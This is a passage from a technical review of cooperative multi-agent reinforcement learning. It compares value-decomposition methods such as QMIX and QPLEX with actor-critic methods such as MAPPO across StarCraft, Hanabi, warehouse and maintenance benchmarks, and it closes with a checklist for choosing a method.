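| Warehouse, tiny | 4 | 0.00 | 11.73 | 6.87 | 17.10 |
| Spread | 4 | −1,278 | −767 | −1,190 | −971 |
| Spread | 5 | −2,531 | −1,801 | −2,313 | −1,910 |
| Spread | 8 | −6,414 | −13,260 | −5,962 | −5,926 |
| Pressure Plate | 4 | −211 | −652 | −282 | −136 |
| Pressure Plate | 6 | −3,462 | −5,184 | −547 | −494 |

The foraging and Pressure Plate results with five or more agents fit the conclusion. But the foraging grid grew with the team, from at most 144 cells to at least 400, and the 2021 results show that a larger grid can ruin QMIX's score without extra agents.

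In Pressure Plate, each agent's reward depends on the distance to its own plate, not on what the others do at that moment. A sum of utilities can represent such a team reward, so non-monotonic immediate rewards are unlikely to explain the losses. But a larger team has to open more doors in the right order, which makes the later rewards harder to reach.

QPLEX beat MAPPO on Spread with four and five agents but scored more than twice as badly with eight. Its confidence interval with eight agents was ±6,200, so some runs must have gone far worse than others. EMC and CDS, which add exploration rewards to QPLEX, scored −6,219 and −6,251 on the same task, close to MAPPO. QPLEX's way of building Q_tot can therefore support a reasonable policy for eight agents, and its failure more likely comes from exploration or unstable training. QMIX came closer to MAPPO as the team grew, scoring about 32% worse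 with four agents and 8% worse with eight.

Parameter sharing also changed with team size on Spread, where QMIX, MAA2C, COMA and MAPPO used a separate network for each agent in teams of four and five but a shared network in teams of eight.

Papadopoulos and colleagues did little tuning. They used default settings for QMIX, MAPPO and MAA2C and took QPLEX's from its original paper, after preliminary tests showed no significant differences. The exploration rate ε fell from 1 to 0.05 over 50,000 steps for QMIX and 200,000 for QPLEX, which is 0.5% and 2% of the 10 million training steps in the foraging tasks. MAPPO and MAA2C had a bonus for keeping their policies random throughout training. This difference may matter a good deal when agents must search a large grid before they see any reward, but no experiment tested it.

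Some of the benchmark's other results are also unrelated to large teams. In Cramped Room, a two-agent cooking task, MAPPO scored 280, QPLEX 87 and QMIX 0. In Cooperative Pong, which also has two agents, QMIX and QPLEX scored nearly 200 and MAPPO scored 13. On Pistonball, where a row of pistons moves a ball, all four methods in the table scored about 991.

On average, a foraging run took 8 hours with QMIX and 13 with QPLEX, but only 2 with MAPPO, so giving every method the same number of steps gives the value-decomposition methods more computing time. Using equal steps also answers part of the objection to the 2021 benchmark, because QMIX still earned no reward in the harder warehouse after 40 million steps.

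### SMACv2 and other results from 2026

SMACv2 randomises the units and starting positions in SMAC's battles so that agents cannot rely on a memorised opening. *MAGIC* (2026), which proposes its own method, compares QMIX and MAPPO on one SMACv2 scenario and five SMAC maps, with five seeds.

| Map | Allied units | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMACv2, Protoss | 5 | 36.8% | 47.5% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 | 78.5% | 90.5% |
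| 6h_vs_8z | 6 | 58.6% | 71.2% |
| corridor | 6 | 48.2% | 54.8% |
| 3s5z | 8 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| MMM2 | 10 | 74.2% | 81.4% |

MAPPO beat QMIX in every scenario, by 2 to 13 points. But QMIX scored 58.6% on 6h_vs_8z and 48.2% on corridor, compared with 9.4% and 84.4% in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. Results for the same method on the same map can therefore differ more between two studies than QMIX and MAPPO differ within this one. The comparison does not explain why MAPPO did better, and a single SMACv2 scenario with five units cannot show whether its lead changes with team size.

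### Does the gap widen with more agents?

Across the 23 SMAC maps in the study by Yu and colleagues, MAPPO's median lead over QMIX was 3.1 points both on maps with two to five allied units and on maps with six to ten. On the three maps with 24 to 27 units, the median lead was 14.1 points, but the individual leads were 0, 14.1 and 54.7. The largest lead, 78.9 points, came on a map with six units. The maps also differ in unit types, terrain and enemy numbers.

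The cooperative card game Hanabi can be played with different numbers of players. Players see everyone's cards except their own and take turns giving hints or playing cards, for a score of up to 25. Yu and colleagues report these average scores.

| Players | MAPPO | IPPO | VDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.89 | 24.00 | 23.83 |
| 3 | 23.77 | 23.25 | 23.71 |
| 4 | 23.57 | 22.52 | 23.03 |
| 5 | 23.04 | 20.75 | 21.28 |

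MAPPO's lead over VDN grows from 0.06 with two players to 1.76 with five. But IPPO, an actor-critic method with no joint value to decompose, declines even more than VDN. MAPPO differs from IPPO only in its critic's input, so the extra information during training seems to matter more as the number of players grows. Payoffs that depend on matching simultaneous actions cannot explain VDN's decline, because only one player acts at a time.

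Results on the other tasks are mixed. In Pressure Plate, QMIX fell further behind MAPPO as the team grew from four to six agents, with its negative score going from 1.5 times MAPPO's to 7 times. QPLEX narrowed the gap in the tiny warehouse, going from 21% of MAPPO's score with two robots to 69% with four. In the radio-network study described earlier, the advantage of actor-critic methods grew with the number of agents.

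*Coordination Matters* (2026) comes closest to changing the number of agents alone, because it keeps the grid and the number of tasks fixed as the team grows. When the team grew from three to five agents on a 10×6 grid with 12 tasks, the returns of MAPPO, MAA2C and IPPO fell significantly, while those of VDN, QMIX and QTRAN did not change significantly. When it grew from five to nine agents on a 50×30 grid with 25 tasks, the returns of all six methods rose. These results are evidence against the claim that VDN and QMIX suffer more than actor-critic methods when agents are added, but the comparison did not include QPLEX.

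## When value decomposition succeeds

VDN ranks an agent's actions by their average payoff over its teammates' behaviour. This does no harm when each agent's action with the highest average payoff is also part of the best joint action, which can happen even when payoffs are not monotonic.

### Why StarCraft suits monotonic methods

Tao and colleagues argue that SMAC meets the condition because one unit's action in one step changes little. Their version of the reward adds up the damage done to enemies, 10 points for each kill and 200 for winning the battle. On the map 3s_vs_5z, each of the five enemies has 150 points of health and shields combined, so a perfect battle yields 750 for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for the win. The damage reward, three quarters of the total, arrives in small amounts, and a unit that picks the wrong action for one step loses only its own share of that step's damage.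 The reward has no penalty like the −12 that a hunter gets for attacking alone.

They also work through a typical decision in which two units choose which of three enemies to shoot. The enemies are identical except that A has slightly less health left than B and C. The numbers are illustrative, not measured in the game.

| | Unit 2 shoots A | Unit 2 shoots B | Unit 2 shoots C | Unit 2 holds fire |
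|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 shoots A | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| Unit 1 shoots B | 1.1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Unit 1 shoots C | 1.1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Unit 1 holds fire | −0.9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The table is non-monotonic because each unit does best by shooting whatever its teammate shoots. But when the teammate acts at random, shooting A averages 0.875, shooting B or C averages 0.775, and holding fire averages −1.225. Both units therefore rank A first, and (A, A) is the best pair. A leads B and C only by the 0.1 bonus for hitting the weaker enemy. Without the bonus, the three targets would tie, although a mismatch would still earn half as much as a match.

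Some measurements support the argument. Tao and colleagues' multi-round method, MRVF, used an action chosen in its second round in about 20% of decisions on SMAC, compared with 30% to nearly 50% on a predator-prey task. The share on the predator-prey task rose with the penalty for attacking alone. Limiting MRVF to a single round reduced its performance only slightly on SMAC.

A richer Q_tot did little to improve final win rates. Each cell gives the number of SMAC scenarios, and methods within five percentage points of each other count as tied. NA²Q is another monotonic method.

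| Method | Scenarios where it was best | Scenarios where it was worst |
|---|---|---|
| MRVF | 6 | 0 |
| NA²Q | 4 | 0 |
| QMIX | 3 | 1 |
| ResQ | 3 | 1 |
| Weighted QMIX | 1 | 2 |
| QPLEX | 1 | 3 |
| QTRAN | 1 | 5 |

MRVF leads partly because its agents see one another's earlier choices while they act. Among methods whose agents act separately, QPLEX, QTRAN and Weighted QMIX can all handle payoffs that QMIX cannot, yet they did worse than QMIX. Tao and colleagues attribute QPLEX's results to suboptimal stable points. They attribute Weighted QMIX's results to an unconstrained network that barely distinguishes between actions, exploration that stays close to the current choice, and low weights that waste part of the samples they apply to. After replacing the network and the exploration rule on 3s_vs_5z, they report that these faults explain the gap between Weighted QMIX and QMIX.

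SMACv2 keeps the same reward design, and MRVF and QMIX had similar win rates on it. These battles are easy for QMIX because of the reward, not because of StarCraft itself. When Gupta and colleagues heavily penalised a team's own losses, QMIX failed on many of the battles.

### Penalties for acting alone

Tao and colleagues isolated that reward effect in the predator-prey task by changing only the penalty. Eight predators hunt eight prey, and each predator has six actions, including "capture". To catch a prey, at least two predators on its square must choose "capture" together. Each catch gives a reward of 10 and removes the prey and its captors, so the team can make at most four catches.

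With no penalty for a lone capture attempt, every method did well. With a penalty of 2, Weighted QMIX still succeeded, but QMIX with its usual exploration schedule did not. With a penalty of 5, most methods learned to avoid capturing and earned about zero reward. ResQ's results varied widely, and only MRVF still did well.

The threshold that Gupta and colleagues derived for two agents beside a prey helps explain the pattern. A predator that picks among its six actions at random captures one time in six, and with such a teammate, capturing looks worse than moving once the penalty exceeds 2.5. Tao and colleagues also trained QMIX with fully random exploration throughout. It learned to catch prey at a penalty of 2, below the threshold, and failed at 5, above it. In a two-agent version, the idealised QMIX would still succeed at penalties up to about 5.5, so the trained network behaved more like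 VDN.

Once exploration has dropped to ε = 0.05 and the team has stopped capturing, a teammate tries to capture only once in 120 steps, so any penalty above about 0.085 makes capturing look bad. Training also does little to correct this. If Q_tot values a joint catch at −2 instead of 10, the squared error is 144, but two agents attempt one together only once in 14,400 steps, so it adds just 0.01 to the average error. A penalty of 2 is therefore harmless while the team is still exploring but prohibitive once it has stopped capturing. Neither problem arises without a penalty.

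### Redundancy with four agents throughout

Penalties are one way to make a task require coordination. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) varies another while keeping the team at four agents. Each agent maintains one component of a deteriorating system. The component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed, and at each step its agent does nothing, inspects it or repairs it, knowing only the estimated condition of its own component. The team pays for inspections and repairs, a small fee for starting work, and a large cost proportional to the probability that the system is down.

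The system runs as long as at least k of its four components work, so it needs all four when k is 4 and only one when k is 1. Because there are only 81 joint actions, the researchers could compute a central plan for comparison. The planning algorithm had not proved this plan optimal after 48 hours, so the comparison is with a near-optimal plan.

For the methods that choose actions separately, the average extra cost over that plan rose from 0.3% when all four components had to work to 10.3% when only one did. The table gives the percentage for each method's best run out of ten, calculated from the published costs.

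| Method | Type | All 4 needed | 3 needed | 2 needed | 1 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | value decomposition | −0.1 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 15.4 |
| QMIX | value decomposition | 0.0 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 12.5 |
| IACC | actor-critic, central critic | 0.2 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| MAPPO | actor-critic, central critic | 0.1 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| IPPO | actor-critic, separate critics | 0.2 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 8.6 |
| IAC | actor-critic, separate critics | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 14.9 |
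| DCMAC | actor-critic, agents see all components | 0.3 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 6.8 |

VDN and QMIX come first when three or four components must work, but by negligible margins (the −0.1 is sampling noise). When two are needed, QMIX is the best of the methods whose agents see only their own component. When one is enough, both do much worse than IACC, MAPPO and IPPO. The gap also appears in the median run, which cost about 60 with QMIX, compared with 55 to 57 for those three methods and 50 for the central plan.

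This experiment added no agents, so team size cannot explain the rise. IGM cannot explain all of it either, because the actor-critic methods also did worse, even DCMAC, whose agents observe the whole system. When one working component was enough, two methods that choose the whole joint action came within 1% of the benchmark. The good plans maintain the two components that are cheapest to repair and let the other two fail, so the agents must take different roles. In the best IACC run, agents 1 and 2 each repaired every five steps, on staggered schedules, while agents 3 and 4 did nothing. The trend also held for systems with two and three components, and with a smaller cost of failure.

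### The two-agent repair game

Bhustali and colleagues use a one-step game to explain why redundancy hurts value decomposition. Two components have failed, and each agent either waits or repairs its own. The costs used here come from their benchmark: 50 for the first repair, 30 for the second, and 240 if the system stays down.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | One working component is enough | Both must work |
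|---|---|---|
| Wait, wait | −240 | −240 |
| Wait, repair | −30 | −270 |
| Repair, wait | −50 | −290 |
| Repair, repair | −80 | −80 |

With uniformly random data, repairing gives a higher average reward than waiting in both games, by 70 for agent 1 and 90 for agent 2, so VDN has both agents repair. This is correct if both components must work, but it wastes agent 1's repair if one is enough.

VDN and QMIX can both represent the best joint action in the redundant game, although Bhustali and colleagues conclude that they cannot. Under either method, the right pair is greedy if agent 1's utility is highest for waiting and agent 2's is highest for repairing. However, neither method can reproduce the payoffs, and the closest fit to random data happens to make two repairs the greedy choice.

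Data from a less random team would favour the right pair of actions. Agent 1 starts to prefer waiting once agent 2 repairs more than 79% of the time, which happens when ε drops below about 0.42. Agent 2 would switch only if ε fell below 0.25 while agent 1 was still repairing. As ε falls slowly, agent 1 stops repairing first, which gives agent 2 good reason to continue. The benchmark runs lowered ε to 0.005, so the over-repairing in this game is probably not the main reason for VDN's 15% loss. The study's cost breakdown also suggests this, since no single item (repairs, inspections, start-up fees or risk) consistently accounts for the excess.

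The game also shows a risk in systems that need every component to work. Suppose all n components have failed, each repair costs the same, and a system failure costs three times the full repair bill, as in the benchmark. An agent whose teammates choose at random will rank repairing first only if 3n / 2^(n−1) is greater than 1. This value is 1.5 with four agents and 0.94 with five, so VDN's first fit would lead teams of five or more to leave the system broken. The benchmark avoids this problem because its components start out working, so each agent can maintain its own component without needing others to repair at the same moment.

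### What a re-tuned QMIX can do

Some of QMIX's reported failures come from its settings. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, left its mixing network alone and changed how it trains:

- They replaced the RMSProp optimiser with Adam, which helped when several copies of the game supplied data in parallel.
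- They computed targets from rewards over several steps, which reduces reliance on the learner's own early estimates. A parameter λ sets how far ahead the targets look, and a high value (0.9) made QMIX worse.
- They kept the replay buffer at 5,000 episodes, because 20,000 made learning unstable.
- On hard maps they lowered ε over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000, which raised the win rate on 6h_vs_8z by 38%. Stretching it to a million steps made training collapse.
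- They widened the networks, which raised the win rate on 3s5z_vs_3s6z by 18%.

The table shows the best median win rates on SMAC's five hardest maps. The second column gives results for QMIX tuned separately for each map. In the last three columns, each method used the same settings on every map, chosen using two of the maps.

| Map | Allied units | QMIX, before | QMIX, tuned per map | QMIX, common settings | QPLEX, common settings | VDN, common settings |
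|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 6 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 | 0% | 93% | 84% | 78% | 87% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8 | 3% | 93% | 75% | 68% | 43% |
| MMM2 | 10 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 56% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three methods reached 100% on the map with the largest team, so value decomposition can work with 27 agents when the reward suits it. The methods differed most on a map with eight units. The scores come from a newer version of StarCraft than most earlier studies used, and the comparison did not include MAPPO, so they are not enough to determine which family of methods is better.

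Averaged over nine hard maps and a predator-prey task, QMIX scored 94.9%, QPLEX 92.5%, VDN 91.2% and Weighted QMIX 90.5%. Hu, Harding and colleagues take this as evidence that performance falls as the monotonicity constraint loosens, but the figures support that only weakly. VDN has the tightest constraint yet scored below QPLEX, and LICA, the method with no constraint, scored 29.2% after the researchers had cut its critic from about 30 million parameters to 0.4 million.

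Their direct test of the monotonicity constraint is better. They took two actor-critic methods, their own RIIT and the existing VMIX, whose critics use QMIX's mixing network and work with or without the constraint. Removing it made both methods learn more slowly on SMAC, and one of them on a predator-prey task as well. They suggest that the constraint helps because non-negative weights leave fewer functions to search. That helps only if the remaining functions include a good one. Their theoretical account of when this is true is nearly circular, because it defines "purely cooperative" tasks in much the same terms as monotonic ones.

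Changing the reward can also help QMIX find the right joint action. In the game that pays 12 when both agents choose the first action and −12 when only one does, QMIX picks the wrong pair of actions, but it picked the right pair when the penalty was reduced to −0.5. This is an easy fix if the penalty was only meant to guide learning. If the penalty represents real harm, such as injury to a hunter, reducing it will teach the agents to take risks that the designer did not intend.

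### Later tests of the tuning

Later work confirms that the settings matter but does not show that any one set is right. *Self-Motivated Multi-Agent Exploration* (2023) varied only the final value of ε. QMIX did better with a final ε of 0.2 on 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and with 0.1 on corridor. VDN behaved similarly. Tao and colleagues returned to one-step targets for every method because multi-step targets gave catastrophic results on 5m_vs_6m and no measurable gain elsewhere.

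On three of the hardest maps in *ReMIX* (2023), QMIX, Weighted QMIX and QPLEX all learned better policies than three policy-based methods that also decompose the joint value. QMIX converged fastest of all the baselines on the corridor map, where the untuned version had scored 0%. The tuned code has since become a common starting point. For example, Baisero and colleagues took their SMACv2 baselines and settings from it.

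A comparison in which only one method has been tuned mostly measures the effect of tuning. This applies both to the tests that QMIX lost and to comparisons of a tuned QMIX with an untuned rival.

### How much reusing data saves

Because value decomposition reuses old experience, it should need fewer steps in the environment. The maintenance study fits this expectation when three or four components had to work. VDN and QMIX slightly outperformed MAPPO and IPPO in those cases, after training for 2.5 million steps rather than 20 million. But they did poorly when one component was enough, despite reusing experience, and IAC, which also learns from a replay buffer, was the weakest method when three or four components had to work.

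Results from very short runs are less clear. *MA-JEPA* (Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested several methods on SMAC with at most 400,000 steps and up to three runs per method. Its own method trains agents inside a learned model of the game.

| Map | Steps | QMIX | MAPPO | MA-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 100,000 | 13.7% | 100% | 97.3% |
| 2s3z | 100,000 | 31.3% | 8.0% | 78.7% |
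| 8m | 100,000 | 83.0% | 65.7% | 92.0% |
| MMM | 100,000 | 3.0% | 20.7% | 91.0% |
| so_many_baneling | 100,000 | 21.7% | 77.0% | 95.0% |
| 3s_vs_4z | 100,000 | 0% | 0% | 74.0% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 200,000 | 0% | 0% | 78.3% |
| corridor | 400,000 | 0% | 0% | 66.0% |

QMIX beat MAPPO on two maps, lost on three and tied at zero on the rest. The scores are imprecise because there were so few runs (MAPPO's standard deviation on 8m was 33 points), but they don't show the clear lead that QMIX's replay buffer is supposed to give it. The learned model reduced the data needed far more than the choice between QMIX and MAPPO did.

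Hu, Harding and colleagues attribute the trouble with large replay buffers to stored experience going out of date faster when several agents are changing at once. A team can therefore reuse only fairly recent steps, which reduces the advantage of off-policy over on-policy learning.

### A checklist for a new task

1. Write down what the team earns when one agent plays its part in the intended joint action and the others don't. If that costs nothing, or very little, start with VDN or QMIX.
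2. If it does cost something, compare the penalty with the reward. For a task that needs two agents with k actions each, random exploration can cope with a penalty of up to about reward / (k − 2). The tolerance shrinks quickly once exploration fades or more agents must act together.
3. Count how many agents have to act at the same moment, and ignore the size of the team until that is done. Forty agents in independent pairs are an easier case than five who must all move at once.
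4. Ask whether some agents ought to do nothing. Where one agent's work makes another's unnecessary, try IACC or MAPPO alongside QMIX, and give each agent its identity as an input.
5. Tune the length of the ε schedule, its final value, λ and the size of the replay buffer before replacing the mixing network. Spend the same effort on the actor-critic method.
6. Compare methods at the number of environment steps the project can afford. With a slow simulator, an off-policy method deserves the first try, and with a fast one the extra steps that MAPPO needs may cost very little.
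7. Build a version with two to four agents that a joint learner or planner can solve, and measure the gap. A method that falls 10% short there has a coordination problem that no amount of scaling will hide.
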